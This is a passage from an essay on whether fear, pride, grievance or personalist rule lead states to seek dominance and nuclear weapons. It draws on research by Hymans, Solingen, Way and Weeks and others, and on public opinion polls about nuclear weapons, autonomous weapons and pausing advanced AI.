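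**Rejecting transparency that a state could safely accept** is weaker evidence, because outsiders can't easily tell how much openness would be safe. They can look at what similar states are willing to show. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the biological weapons treaty, saying that it would miss cheats and expose defence and company secrets. European allies with large drug industries were prepared to accept it, so the commercial risk was probably bearable. However, the United States had a much bigger biological defence programme to protect.

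**Seeking territory** can come from fear too, since states often want a buffer between themselves and an enemy. Jervis quotes the British statesman Arthur Balfour complaining that every few years the generals found a new region they had to guard to protect India. One test of a state's motive is whether it reacts the same way to similar threats elsewhere. Russia says it invaded Ukraine partly to stop NATO from reaching its borders. When Finland joined NATO in 2023, more than doubling the alliance's land border with Russia, Moscow complained but did little. It has also declared five Ukrainian regions to be part of Russia. Donald Trump's demands for Greenland raise a similar doubt about motive, because Denmark already allows American forces to operate there.

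## Do pride and grievance lead states to seek dominance?

Pride and grievance are common, and most proud or aggrieved governments have never tried to dominate anyone, so something else must also lead some states to seek dominance. Popular accounts explain it mainly by these two beliefs. Pride here means exceptionalism, the belief that one's nation has a special role or virtue. Grievance is the belief that others have wronged or humiliated one's nation or denied it its rank. Nuclear weapons are a good subject for studying what else matters, because dozens of governments could have built them.

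### Why so few leaders wanted the bomb

In the 1960s American officials and others expected 15 to 25 countries to have nuclear weapons by the end of the 1970s. In the 1970s some forecasters expected as many as 35 by the end of the 1980s. The technology spread about as widely as they feared, but in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006) the American political scientist Jacques Hymans counted fewer than ten nuclear-armed states.

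Many scholars credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty for the gap between the number of states able to build nuclear weapons and the number that had them. Hymans thinks they overstate its role, because the gap was already wide in the mid-1970s, when the treaty was only beginning to influence governments. For years afterwards, inspectors visited only the sites that governments declared, which did little to reassure a government that suspected its neighbour of cheating. Yet very few governments cheated. Hymans concludes that most leaders complied because they had never much wanted a bomb, which is what Downs and colleagues would expect.

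He may underestimate how many states were tempted. Harald Müller and Andreas Schmidt counted about three dozen that had once pursued military uses of nuclear energy, according to H-Diplo's *Article Review 1142* (2022). Their count probably includes modest studies as well as serious programmes, but it suggests that many governments considered a bomb before deciding against it.

### Fear, pride and the decision

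Hymans argues that leaders cannot really calculate whether a bomb would make their country safer, since a small arsenal might deter an enemy or provoke it to strike first. He recalls in *Understanding the Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* that in 1965 Stephen Cohen, an American specialist on India, counted 34 dilemmas that Indian elites were discussing as they considered a bomb. Hymans argues that leaders in this position rely instead on their sense of what the nation naturally is, which he calls their national identity conception.

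He sorts these conceptions along two dimensions in *Leaders' national identity conceptions and nuclear choices*, a chapter of the 2006 book. Solidarity is about whether a leader sees the main rival simply as an enemy or as a fellow member of some larger community. (Rivals can compete hard within a community, as sports teams do.) Status is about whether the leader thinks the nation is naturally the rival's equal or better, or naturally below it. Together the dimensions give four types of leader, for whom Hymans predicts different nuclear policies:

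| Type | View of the nation and its rival | Emotion | Seek the bomb? | Resist the non-proliferation system? | Seek a nuclear umbrella? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppositional nationalist | Enemies, and we are their equals or better | Fear and pride | Likely | Likely | Ambiguous to likely |
| Oppositional subaltern | Enemies, and we are below them | Fear | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely |
| Sportsmanlike nationalist | Rivals in a shared community, and we are their equals or better | Pride | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely |
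| Sportsmanlike subaltern | Rivals in a shared community, and we are below them | Neither | Unlikely | Unlikely | Ambiguous to unlikely |

Fear makes leaders overestimate a threat, confuse different kinds of danger and act in a hurry. It also makes them want to feel calmer, and a terrible weapon can calm them even if it makes the country no safer. Pride makes them overestimate what the nation can do alone and underestimate the risk of accidents. It also makes them enjoy not needing anyone's help. A leader with fear alone looks for a protector, and one with pride alone sees no threat to build a bomb against. A leader with both, Hymans argues, will quickly decide to build the bomb, without much study, if the country has some nuclear experience, has frequent dealings with the enemy, and gives its leader a fair degree of control over the state.

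To classify leaders without looking at their nuclear decisions, Hymans counted paragraphs in their speeches. Hymans (2008), in *Assessing North Korean Nuclear Intentions and Capacities*, sets out the rules, which produce two scores between 0 and 1:

- **Opposition** is the number of paragraphs that mention the main rival, divided by that number plus the number that mention a wider community to which both countries belong.
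- **Nationalism** is the share of the paragraphs about the rival that mention no wider community at all.

Suppose a leader mentions the rival in 30 paragraphs and a shared community, such as "the world", in 20. The opposition score is 30 ÷ (30 + 20), or 0.6. If 6 of the 30 paragraphs about the rival also mention a wider community, such as an alliance, the nationalism score is (30 − 6) ÷ 30, or 0.8.

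Hymans scored North Korea's New Year messages from 1975 to 2008 for opposition and nationalism, treating foreigners in general as the rival. The scores were 0.54 and 0.75 in 1985–89, under Kim Il Sung, and 0.88 and 0.89 in 2006–08, under his son Kim Jong Il. Records from Soviet, East German and Hungarian archives fit the diagnosis, since North Korean officials were already showing interest in a bomb in the 1960s, well before the end of the Cold War left their country isolated. Hymans was less successful in judging what North Korea could do. He thought bad management might cause the programme to fail, but North Korea, which had then tested one device, has since tested five more.

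The nationalism score seems the weaker of the two, because it counts a leader's mention of a wider community as a sign of low self-confidence. An American president who talks about the free world, for example, is not admitting weakness.

### Four countries that could have built it

Hymans tested the theory on France, Australia, Argentina and India.

Hymans dates France's decision to build a bomb to 1954. French politicians had good reason to fear Germany, which had invaded three times in seventy years. Hymans (2021) explains in *Identity, Emotions, and Nuclear Proliferation* that the nationalists who wanted a bomb and the pro-European politicians who opposed one were about equally afraid, but disagreed about whether France could stand up to Germany alone.

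Robert Menzies, Australia's prime minister from 1949 to 1966, feared Asian communism and thought Australia could not resist it without Britain and the United States. *Isotopes and Identity* (Hymans, 2000) describes how he agreed to let Britain test atomic bombs in Australia without consulting his cabinet or asking for anything in return, hoping to tie Britain to Australia's defence. In 1961 he asked Britain to recognise that it was obliged to supply nuclear weapons "if ever necessary". John Gorton, prime minister from 1968 to 1971, shared Menzies's fear but was also proud, and he wanted Australia to rely on itself and have its own bomb. In 1969 he committed the country to a large reactor at Jervis Bay, partly for its military uses, as the Lowy Institute recounts. Gough Whitlam's government, elected in 1972, was proud of Australia's independence but did not fear China, and it ratified the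 Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1973.

Hymans concluded that Argentina never pursued a nuclear bomb, even under the military government of 1976 to 1983, which was secretly building a plant to enrich uranium. Outsiders generally assumed that this government was working on a bomb, and Hymans had expected to confirm it, but a nuclear official showed him secret papers, including minutes, budgets and plant blueprints, that helped change his mind. The uranium was meant for submarine reactors. Conrado Varotto, who had run the enrichment programme, told him, "The bomb is in the human heart or it isn't." The generals saw Brazil as a rival but never as a mortal enemy.

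Hymans estimates that India could have built a bomb from 1958, but he dates its decision to do so to 1998, when Atal Bihari Vajpayee of the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party became prime minister. Vajpayee ordered nuclear tests within weeks, though a panel his government had appointed to study the question had hardly begun work. According to Hymans, Vajpayee told his men that "there was no need for much thought."

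### Does the evidence bear the weight?

In *Divining Nuclear Intentions*, Potter and Mukhatzhanova (2008) reviewed the book together with a rival one by the political scientist Etel Solingen. They thought the two books represented the best research at the time, but noted "a tendency to overinterpret evidence".

The Indian case shows why one might worry. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 under Indira Gandhi. Her son Rajiv reportedly authorised the building of weapons in 1989, and in 1995 Narasimha Rao's government prepared a test, then dropped it after American satellites spotted the work and Washington protested. Vajpayee acted fast, but leaders with a different idea of India had nearly completed the work before him. Hymans concedes that his date of 1998 is open to question.

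Gorton is a difficult case for the opposite reason. Hymans classes him as the only oppositional nationalist among Australian prime ministers, but he never decided to build a bomb, and his government signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970. *Australia and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, a volume of documents from Australia's foreign ministry, helps explain this. The ministry's predecessor pressed for an early signature while other agencies wanted to keep the option of a weapon, so Gorton did not have full control. Australian Book Review's *Fact or Fission?* offers another explanation, that Australia gave up the bomb under American pressure. *Three visions of the bomb* (2010) objects that Hymans divides Australian history too neatly into phases, when Australians held several views of nuclear weapons at once.

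Australia was not a real test either, because Hymans revised his theory after studying it. He had originally thought that fear of an enemy was enough to make a leader seek a bomb. In Australia he found that every prime minister from Menzies to William McMahon, who left office in 1972, had that fear, but only Gorton pushed hard for a bomb, so he added pride to the theory on the flight to New Delhi. Argentina is the most convincing case, because he had completed the theory before he arrived there and the evidence overturned his expectations.

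Solingen, in *Author's Response*, argues that the way leaders stay in power explains why East Asia and the Middle East took different nuclear paths from about 1970. Some leaders promise voters and businesses growth through foreign trade and investment, which a bomb programme would put at risk. Others rely on state industries, the army and nationalism, so they lose less by building a bomb and can use it to win support at home. Taiwan faced a constant threat of invasion but gave in readily when the United States objected to its nuclear work, because its rulers depended on exports. North Korea wanted a bomb even though both China and the Soviet Union protected it. Solingen accepts that military threats also mattered, in some cases more than domestic politics.

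Hymans replies that Solingen's theory covers movement towards a bomb but does not explain whether or when a leader decides to get one. India also fits her theory poorly, because it tested a bomb seven years after it began opening its economy. Hymans's theory probably explains what makes a leader want the weapon, while Solingen's explains what makes a leader consider the consequences of getting it. Hymans expects sanctions to have little effect on an oppositional nationalist. Solingen expects a mixture of rewards and penalties to work if it strengthens the people in the country who gain from trade.

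### Wanting a bomb and wanting dominance

Hymans's theory is about who wants the bomb, but people often use it to explain who wants dominance. France did not expect its bomb to let it give orders to the Soviet Union, and Pakistan wanted the bomb largely because India had it. For a weaker country, a nuclear weapon is mainly a way to avoid being dominated.

An oppositional nationalist can refuse to sign without seeking dominance. Such a leader might prefer a world in which nobody had the weapon, but believes that the enemy is hostile by nature, so no inspection report will be reassuring for long. The simple model of two rivals, in which better inspection persuades a frightened state to sign, assumes that the government will believe the inspectors, and this leader's government might not.

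Hymans uses the term "sportsmanlike nationalists" for leaders who feel national pride without fear. He expects them to resist a treaty that divides the world into nuclear haves and have-nots, but thinks they could probably accept universal disarmament. If he is right, campaigners who see every proud government as an obstacle will overlook some possible supporters.

### Nations that believe they are special

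In 2009 Barack Obama said that he believed in American exceptionalism, just as he suspected that the British believed in theirs and the Greeks in theirs. Many nations do have a version of the belief:

- In the **United States** it is usually about spreading liberty and keeping order. Madeleine Albright, then secretary of state, called the country "the indispensable nation" in 1998.
- **Chinese** officials often present their country as peaceful by tradition and incapable of behaving like the Western empires.
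- **Russia**'s 2023 foreign policy doctrine describes the country as a distinct civilisation, an idea with much older religious roots.
- **India**'s first prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, thought India had a moral role in the world, and he called for a halt to nuclear tests in 1954.
- Charles de Gaulle wrote that "**France** cannot be France without greatness." France stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992.
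- **Costa Rica** takes pride in having had no army since 1948, and one of its diplomats presided over the negotiations on the nuclear ban treaty.

So the belief can make a government support common rules enthusiastically, but it becomes an obstacle when the government concludes that the rules should bind only others. The Canadian scholar Michael Ignatieff made this point about the United States in *American Exceptionalism and Human Rights* (2005). He distinguished three American habits: claiming exemptions from treaties the country supports for everyone else, judging friends more gently than enemies, and ignoring foreign law in domestic courts. He found it odd that a country with these habits had also done more than almost any other to create the treaties.

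The United States' handling of the Chemical Weapons Convention is a good example of the first habit. It ratified the treaty in 1997 and destroyed its stockpile, but its law implementing the treaty lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis. The United States accepted the main burden of an equal law while limiting other countries' ability to check its compliance.

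It is much harder to show that exceptionalism causes governments to refuse treaties. Most of the research consists of case studies, and Americans' belief in their country's special role is too constant to explain why its decisions vary. The Senate approved the chemical weapons treaty with 74 votes in 1997 and rejected the nuclear test ban two years later, with 48 votes in favour. The country's idea of itself changed little between those votes, or between its yes vote on autonomous weapons in 2024 and its no vote in 2025. In Ignatieff's own volume, the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik instead attributed the American record on human rights treaties to the country's power, its stable democracy, and the requirement for two thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, which lets a conservative minority block almost any of them.

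The way great powers treat international courts also suggests that power matters more than what a country believes about itself. The United States ignored a judgment in favour of Nicaragua in 1986. Russia refused to take part when the Netherlands sued over a Greenpeace ship that Russia had seized in 2013, though it later paid compensation. China called a 2016 ruling on the South China Sea null and void. These three countries have very different ideas of what makes them special. India also thinks of itself as special, but it accepted a 2014 ruling that gave Bangladesh about three quarters of a disputed area of sea. Three cases and one exception prove little, but they fit the simpler view that states exempt themselves when they can get away with it and then use their national story to justify it.

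### What humiliation does

Scholars have studied grievance more systematically, mostly as a concern with status, meaning a country's recognised rank.

Deborah Welch Larson and Alexei Shevchenko followed Russia and China through several centuries in *Quest for Status* (2019). They used a theory from social psychology, which holds that a group unhappy with its rank can copy the leading group in the hope of admission, compete with it directly, or look for another field in which to excel. Russia and China have done all three at different times, and Larson and Shevchenko think they compete when other routes to recognition seem closed. If so, a just law would have better prospects, because established powers can easily offer recognition. But Steven Ward has objected that the psychologists were describing individuals who leave a low-ranking group for a better one, which a country cannot do. Hymans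 likewise complained of "half-baked" uses of the same theory. The account also seems hard to refute, because a historian can choose among the three responses after the event.

Jonathan Renshon's *Fighting for Status* (2017) measures a country's status by which others sent diplomats to it, giving more weight to diplomats from high-ranking countries. Renshon then grouped countries with those they probably compare themselves to. A country has a status deficit if its status is lower than its power would predict. Over almost two centuries, countries with larger deficits were more likely to start wars and smaller armed disputes. Starting a conflict and winning one both tended to raise a country's status over the next five and ten years. In a separate experiment with students and experienced officials, Renshon found that fear of losing status made people more inclined to keep putting money into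 a losing investment, though those who felt powerful were less affected.

The evidence from diplomat numbers has more than one possible explanation. Governments send fewer diplomats to countries they expect to cause trouble, so aggression may come before the deficit. A rising power also almost always has a deficit, because other countries add embassies more slowly than its military grows, and it has more opportunities to fight.

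Joslyn Barnhart argues in *The Consequences of Humiliation* (2020) that states are more aggressive after a humiliating defeat or loss than other states in a similar position, often toward countries that had no part in the humiliation. France, for example, seized colonies in Africa and Asia after Prussia defeated it and took Alsace and part of Lorraine in 1871. Barnhart also finds that humiliated states pursue advanced weapons at higher rates. But some states lost a war because they were already aggressive, so humiliation may not explain their later aggression. Careful comparisons reduce this problem but don't remove it.

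### Russia, China and lost rank

Vladimir Putin called the collapse of the Soviet Union a geopolitical catastrophe in 2005, and has complained ever since that the West treated Russia as a defeated country. The collapse alone doesn't explain the invasion of Ukraine, because Russia still signed treaties limiting its long-range nuclear weapons in 2002 and 2010. Something that changed must also have contributed, such as Russia's recovery, NATO's expansion or Putin's growing control at home. We can't tell which from his speeches, because a leader who feared NATO and one who wanted an empire back would both talk about humiliation.

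China's official history describes a century of humiliation that began with the Opium War of 1839–42, after which foreign powers forced China to sign what Chinese people still call the unequal treaties. Schools teach that backward countries take beatings, which is also an argument for leading in technologies such as AI. In *Never Forget National Humiliation* (2012), Zheng Wang describes how the Communist Party made this story central to schooling after it crushed the protests of 1989. Yet in the 1990s China also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, signed the nuclear test ban and opened its chemical plants to international inspectors. The story did not by itself keep China out of arms treaties, though it may matter more now that China is strong enough to act on it.

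### Two kinds of grievance

China complains that the unequal treaties imposed rules on it that the other powers did not accept for themselves. Putin's grievance is partly similar, since Russia objects that NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 without the Security Council's approval. But Russia also wants to regain influence over its neighbours that they do not want it to have. A just law could remove the complaint about unequal rules, but it could not give Russia that influence, because its neighbours are entitled to equal treatment too.

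David Welch's *Justice and the Genesis of War* (1993) examines five wars, from the Crimean War to the Falklands War, looking for leaders who were trying to get what they thought was rightfully theirs. It finds that this motive was important in most of the wars and least important in the Second World War. People who believe they are recovering stolen property take larger risks and are reluctant to compromise, since half of what they are owed feels like an insult. Argentina's rulers in 1982 risked a war with a nuclear-armed state for islands of little economic value. But people with a grievance may stop once they get what they are owed, whereas ambition for its own sake has no such limit.

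India's objection to the Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best-known grievance about an unequal arms law. In 1988 Rajiv Gandhi proposed a plan to abolish all nuclear weapons by 2010. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, which India saw as making the privilege of the five recognised nuclear powers permanent. After India's 1998 nuclear tests, Jaswant Singh, one of Prime Minister Vajpayee's closest advisers, defended them in an article titled "Against Nuclear Apartheid".

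If India's complaint about unequal laws was sincere, it should accept equal ones, and on chemical weapons it did. It was an original party to the 1993 convention, declared about a thousand tonnes of mustard agent, and finished destroying it under inspection in 2009. India made the declaration even though it was embarrassing to admit having the weapons after promising Pakistan in 1992 never to make them.

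On nuclear weapons the record is less clear. India stayed away from the 2017 negotiations on the nuclear ban treaty, saying that it preferred a forum that included the nuclear powers and could deal with verification. That is a reasonable position for a country whose rivals China and Pakistan also stayed away. But in 2008, after India lobbied hard, the countries that control nuclear exports gave it an exemption that let it buy reactors and fuel without giving up its weapons or joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India seems to have objected to that treaty's division between nuclear haves and have-nots partly because it was classed as a have-not. Solingen doubts that the nuclear powers' failure to disarm is the main reason why states seek the bomb, but thinks it gives the people who want one "added pretexts" and weakens their opponents at home.

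Germany between the wars had both kinds of grievance. The Treaty of Versailles limited its army to 100,000 men and banned it from having tanks or an air force. The victors presented this as a first step towards disarming everyone, but did not follow it up for more than a decade. At the Geneva disarmament conference Germany demanded the same rules as the others, and in December 1932 Britain, France, Italy and the United States conceded that it should have equal rights within a system that gave security to all. Many foreigners thought the demand fair, and an agreement on those terms might have satisfied much of German opinion. But Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. He went on demanding equality in public until October, when he withdrew Germany from the conference and the League of Nations. He then rearmed to conquer territory in the east, which no equal treaty could have given him.

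## Do rulers want dominance more than their citizens do?

Four weeks after Hitler took Germany out of the disarmament conference in 1933, he held a plebiscite on the decision. Officials announced that 95 per cent of voters had approved it. By then his government had banned all other parties, so nobody can tell from the result what Germans wanted.

Many people believe that nations would live peacefully under common rules if a few rulers didn't want power. Researchers can test this by comparing rulers whom nobody can overrule with rulers who answer to a party, an army or voters. Pollsters can also ask citizens directly, though the answers are more reliable in some countries than in others.

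### Rulers whom nobody can overrule

For years, statistical studies found that dictatorships were about as likely as democracies to seek nuclear weapons. In *Making it Personal*, the American political scientists Way and Weeks (2012) thought these studies had missed something by treating all dictatorships alike. Many dictators have to keep a party or the generals content. Nikita Khrushchev's Soviet colleagues, for example, removed him in 1964. In a personalist regime, one person controls the state, and the party and army can do little to restrain them.

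To identify these regimes, Way and Weeks combined the answers to eight questions, mostly from data that the political scientist Barbara Geddes had collected:

- Does the leader's personal favour decide who gets high office?
- Do specialists on the country regard its top ruling committee as a rubber stamp?
- Does the leader choose most members of that committee?
- Does the leader personally control the security forces?
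- Does the first leader's successor or heir come from the same family, clan, tribe or ethnic minority?
- Has the leader disrupted the normal military hierarchy or created new forces with personal loyalty?
- Has the regime killed, jailed or exiled officers who dissent or who come from other groups?
- If the leader is a soldier, do other officers have little say in most decisions?

On this index Stalin and Mao were personalist rulers, but Khrushchev and Jiang Zemin were not.

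Scholars disagree about which countries had nuclear weapons programmes, so Way and Weeks ran their tests on two lists. The first, which Way had compiled with Sonali Singh, includes Argentina, Australia, Egypt and Libya. The second, by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke, omits those four but includes Romania, Sweden and Yugoslavia. (Hymans would take Argentina and Australia off the first list, since he concluded that neither ever decided to build a bomb.) The results for 1946 to 2009 were as follows:

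| | Singh and Way's list | Jo and Gartzke's list |
|---|---|---|
| Share of years in which personalist regimes sought a bomb | 7% | 5.4% |
| The same share for all other regimes | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Odds of seeking a bomb, relative to other regimes (strictest model) | 4.95 times | 6.11 times |
| Yearly risk of starting a programme, relative to other regimes (basic model) | 2.49 times | 2.39 times |
| Programmes started | 17 | 15 |

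The strictest model adjusts for a country's wealth, power and number of neighbours, and leaves out economies too small for a bomb programme. Way and Weeks did not adjust for how often a country gets into conflicts, because personalist rulers start more of them, so adjusting would hide part of the effect of personalist rule.

The direction of the result is more reliable than its size. The raw percentages imply odds roughly 3.5 and 2 times as high on the two lists, while the simplest models give about 11 and 25 times. The effect held when Way and Weeks dropped North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya one at a time. But even on the first list, personalist regimes were not seeking a bomb in 93 per cent of the years they ruled.

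Counting years also makes slow programmes look like strong ambition, as with Libya, which sought a bomb for 33 years without getting one. Measuring the yearly risk of starting a programme avoids this problem but relies on very few cases. If personalist rule made no difference, chance would produce a gap as large as 2.49 about seven times in a hundred, so this result falls just short of the usual standard of evidence. These figures come from the draft. *Making It Personal* (Way and Weeks 2014), the published version, reached the same conclusion.

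### What a bomb does for the ruler

States usually say they want nuclear weapons for national security. Way and Weeks think personalist rulers also want them for their own survival in office.

Such a ruler has reason to fear foreign intervention, but also a strong army at home, which could stage a coup. Saddam Hussein restricted communication even between his senior officers, so Iraqi units could barely train together. A nuclear programme is safer than a strong army for the ruler, because it puts military power in the hands of scientists, who are unlikely to attempt a coup. Once the bomb exists, foreign governments also have to worry about who would control it if the regime fell.

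Personalist rulers also find it easier to ignore the hardship their nuclear programmes cause. North Korea kept funding its programme during the famine of the 1990s. A ruler can also benefit from sanctions by blaming foreigners for the country's poverty. However, Way and Weeks acknowledge a finding by Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright that sanctions destabilise personalist dictators more than others, perhaps because personalists rely on foreign income to pay their supporters.

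Way and Weeks also suggest that people who become personalist dictators tend to be narcissists who want nuclear weapons to match their self-image. This part of the argument is weaker. One of their examples is Muammar Gaddafi, who gathered more than 200 African kings and tribal rulers in 2008 and presented himself as their "king of kings". But he had given up Libya's nuclear programme five years earlier, so he evidently still had a grand self-image after he stopped seeking the weapons.

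In 2011 Libyan rebels overthrew and killed Gaddafi with the help of NATO air strikes. The Wilson Center's *Nuclear Weapons in International Politics* points out that Gaddafi and Saddam both ended their nuclear programmes and later lost power and their lives, which gives other dictators a personal motive to keep their programmes. North Korea's foreign ministry publicly drew this lesson within days of the first strikes on Libya.

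This motive is a problem even for a perfectly fair law. An equal ban on nuclear weapons would protect a country from other countries' nuclear weapons, but Saddam and Gaddafi fell to ordinary aircraft, soldiers and rebels. A ruler in their position might want a bomb even if all nine nuclear-armed countries gave theirs up. Inspections would not reassure such a ruler either. A promise by the great powers not to overthrow the regime might help, but they can hardly promise to protect it from its own people.

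### Rulers who were once rebels

A ruler's past may matter too. In *When Leaders Matter*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2013) recorded whether each of 1,322 leaders who held office between 1945 and 2000 had ever tried to overthrow a government. They counted coup plotters and guerrillas, but also peaceful campaigners such as Jawaharlal Nehru and wartime resisters such as Charles de Gaulle.

Fuhrmann and Horowitz counted 41 leaders in 16 countries who sought nuclear weapons. Of these, 29 were former rebels, although former rebels account for only about 36 per cent of the years in the sample. With other factors held equal, they found former rebels 542 per cent more likely than other leaders to seek nuclear weapons, or more than six times as likely.

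Fuhrmann and Horowitz explain this partly by what leaders learn as rebels. Former rebels know how easily a government can fall, and many have fought for their country's independence, so they are reluctant to rely on an ally's protection. Mao feared that countries without the bomb would have to obey the others like "nuclear slaves". People who join rebellions also tend to accept risks, and those who win may come to expect their gambles to succeed. Fuhrmann and Horowitz suggest that rebellion may be one source of oppositional nationalism, the mixture of fear and pride that Hymans found in leaders who wanted the bomb.

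Fourteen of the 29 rebels come from France and Yugoslavia, seven from each, where many politicians of that generation had resisted the German occupation. The seven French prime ministers served between 1954 and 1959, and all inherited or continued the same programme. Fuhrmann and Horowitz report that the result changes little when they leave out every French leader, or when they count only the leaders who started programmes.

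Some of the classifications are also debatable. Indira Gandhi counts as a non-rebel, although the British jailed her in 1942 during the campaign for independence. John Vorster of South Africa, whom the government interned during the Second World War for his part in a pro-Nazi movement, counts as a rebel. Fuhrmann (2015) later wrote that rebel experience is "by no means the only variable" that could help predict who will want nuclear weapons.

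Neither study measures whether leaders want dominance. A former rebel who never wants to take orders again and a dictator who fears being overthrown and killed might both build nuclear weapons without planning to use them against their neighbours, though they would still be difficult treaty partners.

### More explanations than cases

Between 15 and 17 nuclear weapons programmes began in six decades, and scholars have proposed far more causes than there were programmes. For example, *Who Pursues the Bomb?* (Matsuura, Kubota and colleagues, 2024) found that leaders who had studied in the West were generally less likely to seek nuclear weapons, but that those who had studied in a Western nuclear power were more likely to. With so few programmes, some patterns like this will appear by chance.

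In *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, Bell (2016) tested 31 factors that earlier studies had called important. He checked how well each held up when combined with others and whether it helped predict cases he had held back. Few explained the record of proliferation well, and even fewer improved the predictions.

Bell accepted that the weak factors may still matter, since researchers may have measured them badly. Solingen and Malnight (2023) agreed in their reply, *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, and gave an example. Studies often use the ratio of trade to national income to measure whether a government favours an open economy, but South Korea's ratio was still very low when President Park Chung-hee turned the country towards exports in 1964. Kaplow has since found that the causes of proliferation have shifted over the nuclear age, so a pattern from Stalin's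 time may not hold for today's rulers.

Way and Weeks's argument is stronger than a bare correlation because there is a clear reason personalist rule should matter, and histories of Iraq, Libya and North Korea support it. The exact multiples are much less reliable.

### Bombs that voters liked

Five of the nine nuclear-armed countries (the United States, Britain, France, India and Israel) started their nuclear programmes under elected governments. Way and Weeks also found no significant difference between democracies and non-personalist dictatorships. Elections therefore do not seem to be what restrains governments, though Way and Weeks mention research by Steven Miller and Scott Sagan which found that democracies keep their commitments more reliably once they join the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

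Voters sometimes want nuclear weapons more than their leaders do. After India's tests in May 1998, a poll in its big cities found about nine in ten people approved. In Pakistan, the opposition leader Benazir Bhutto threw her bangles into a crowd to taunt the prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, for not testing in response. He ordered a test within weeks. Way and Weeks say that nuclear weapons have often been popular in France too.

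But the public usually got its say only after the decision. In 1947 Clement Attlee's committee of six ministers decided to build a British bomb without telling the full cabinet, and Parliament learned of it more than a year later. Fuhrmann and Horowitz describe nuclear programmes as among the most secretive government programmes, even in democracies. So in Britain, and probably in Israel and India too, a few people chose to build the weapon, and the public then got used to it or became proud of it.

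The popularity of nuclear tests also had limits. India's governing party, the BJP, lost state elections in Delhi and Rajasthan six months after the country's tests, when voters were angry about the price of onions. Most French people opposed Jacques Chirac's decision to resume nuclear tests in 1995, though few wanted France to give up the bomb.

### What people say about autonomous weapons

The widest survey on autonomous weapons is Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021), which covered 20,505 adults in 28 countries. Ipsos described the weapons as "capable of independently selecting targets and attacking those targets without human intervention" and asked people how they felt about using them in war. On average, 61 per cent were opposed and 21 per cent were in favour. Two thirds of the opponents said that machines should not be allowed to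 kill.

The national figures below come from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Opposition to killer robots remains strong*. Members of the campaign commissioned the poll. The last column gives each government's votes on the UN resolutions about these weapons.

| Country | Opposed to using them | Approximate sample | Government's votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 73% | 500 | Abstained 2023–25 |
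| Germany | 68% | 1,000 | Yes in 2024 |
| Russia | 58% | 500 | No every time |
| Britain | 56% | 1,000 | Yes in 2024 |
| United States | 55% | 1,000 | Yes in 2024, no in 2025 and 2026 |
| China | 53% | 1,000 | Abstained in 2026 |
| Israel | 53% | 500 | Abstained twice, then no |
| France | 47% | 1,000 | Yes in 2024 |
| India | 36% | 500 | No in 2023, abstained in 2024 |

Public opposition doesn't reliably predict how a government votes. Turkey's government is among the bluntest opponents of a treaty, although its public was the second most opposed to the weapons among the 28 countries. France voted for the resolution, although less than half of its public opposed the weapons (30 per cent were unsure). India was the only country where most people (56 per cent) supported using them.

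These figures have a margin of error of 3.5 points either way for the larger samples and 5 for the smaller ones, so Israel's 53 per cent may not have been a majority. Ipsos also warns that its respondents in China, India, Israel, Russia and Turkey were more urban, educated or affluent than their countries' populations.

A newer survey, *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch 2026), gives a rather different picture. In January 2026, Ipsos asked 1,000 people in each of nine countries for the study how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The countries were China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. The uses ranged from studying satellite images to a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention".

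The last of these was the least popular everywhere, yet the average answer fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, where it was 3.89. In 2020, most people asked about "lethal autonomous weapons systems" opposed them, while in 2026 people asked about a defence system destroying enemy units were mildly favourable. The full-scale war in Ukraine, which began between the two surveys, may explain some of the difference, but the wording probably explains much of it.

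Jungherr and colleagues also found that only about 5 per cent of the variation in support for military AI was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. Nationality is therefore a poor predictor of a person's views on the subject, so it is misleading to talk about what "the Chinese" or "the Americans" will accept.

### Nuclear weapons and advanced AI

Japan's government refuses to join the nuclear ban treaty, but about three quarters of respondents in a 2019 survey there by Jonathan Baron, Rebecca Davis Gibbons and Stephen Herzog said it should. Matsuura and colleagues also cite long-standing public support in Germany and the Netherlands for removing American nuclear weapons from those countries.

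But when people picture a war, many are willing to use nuclear weapons. In 2015, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino described a war with Iran to Americans and asked about a nuclear strike on an Iranian city that would avoid an invasion in which about 20,000 Americans would die. About 59 per cent said they would approve of the strike, even when told it would kill two million civilians.

Many people also know little about the subject. In a July 2026 poll of 1,559 American adults, YouGov (2026) found that 77 per cent named the United States as a country with nuclear weapons, but only 45 per cent named Israel and 33 per cent France. Large majorities were worried about Iran or North Korea having nuclear weapons. That worry could lead someone to support a ban that applies equally to all countries, or to want more American weapons.

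The best recent poll on limits to advanced AI comes from the firm Public First, which questioned more than 2,000 people in each of six Western countries for Politico in September 2026. РБК-Україна reported that 45 to 51 per cent, depending on the country, thought AI was already advanced enough and that work on more powerful models should pause, while 31 to 40 per cent wanted the work to continue. More than half in every country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

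Americans who voted for Donald Trump were split, with 44 per cent for a pause and 40 per cent against. Yet nearly half of them also agreed that the United States must not fall behind other countries in AI, even if keeping its lead meant taking risks. Some people probably hold both views, and would want a pause if China joined it and a race if China refused.

Public First did not survey China, Russia or India, but some evidence suggests the Chinese public would be less worried. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 reports that 83 per cent of Chinese respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products, against 39 per cent of Americans. In the nine-country survey, support for military AI was also higher in China and Taiwan than in Europe, and seeing benefits in AI was the strongest predictor of that support.

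### Why the answers move

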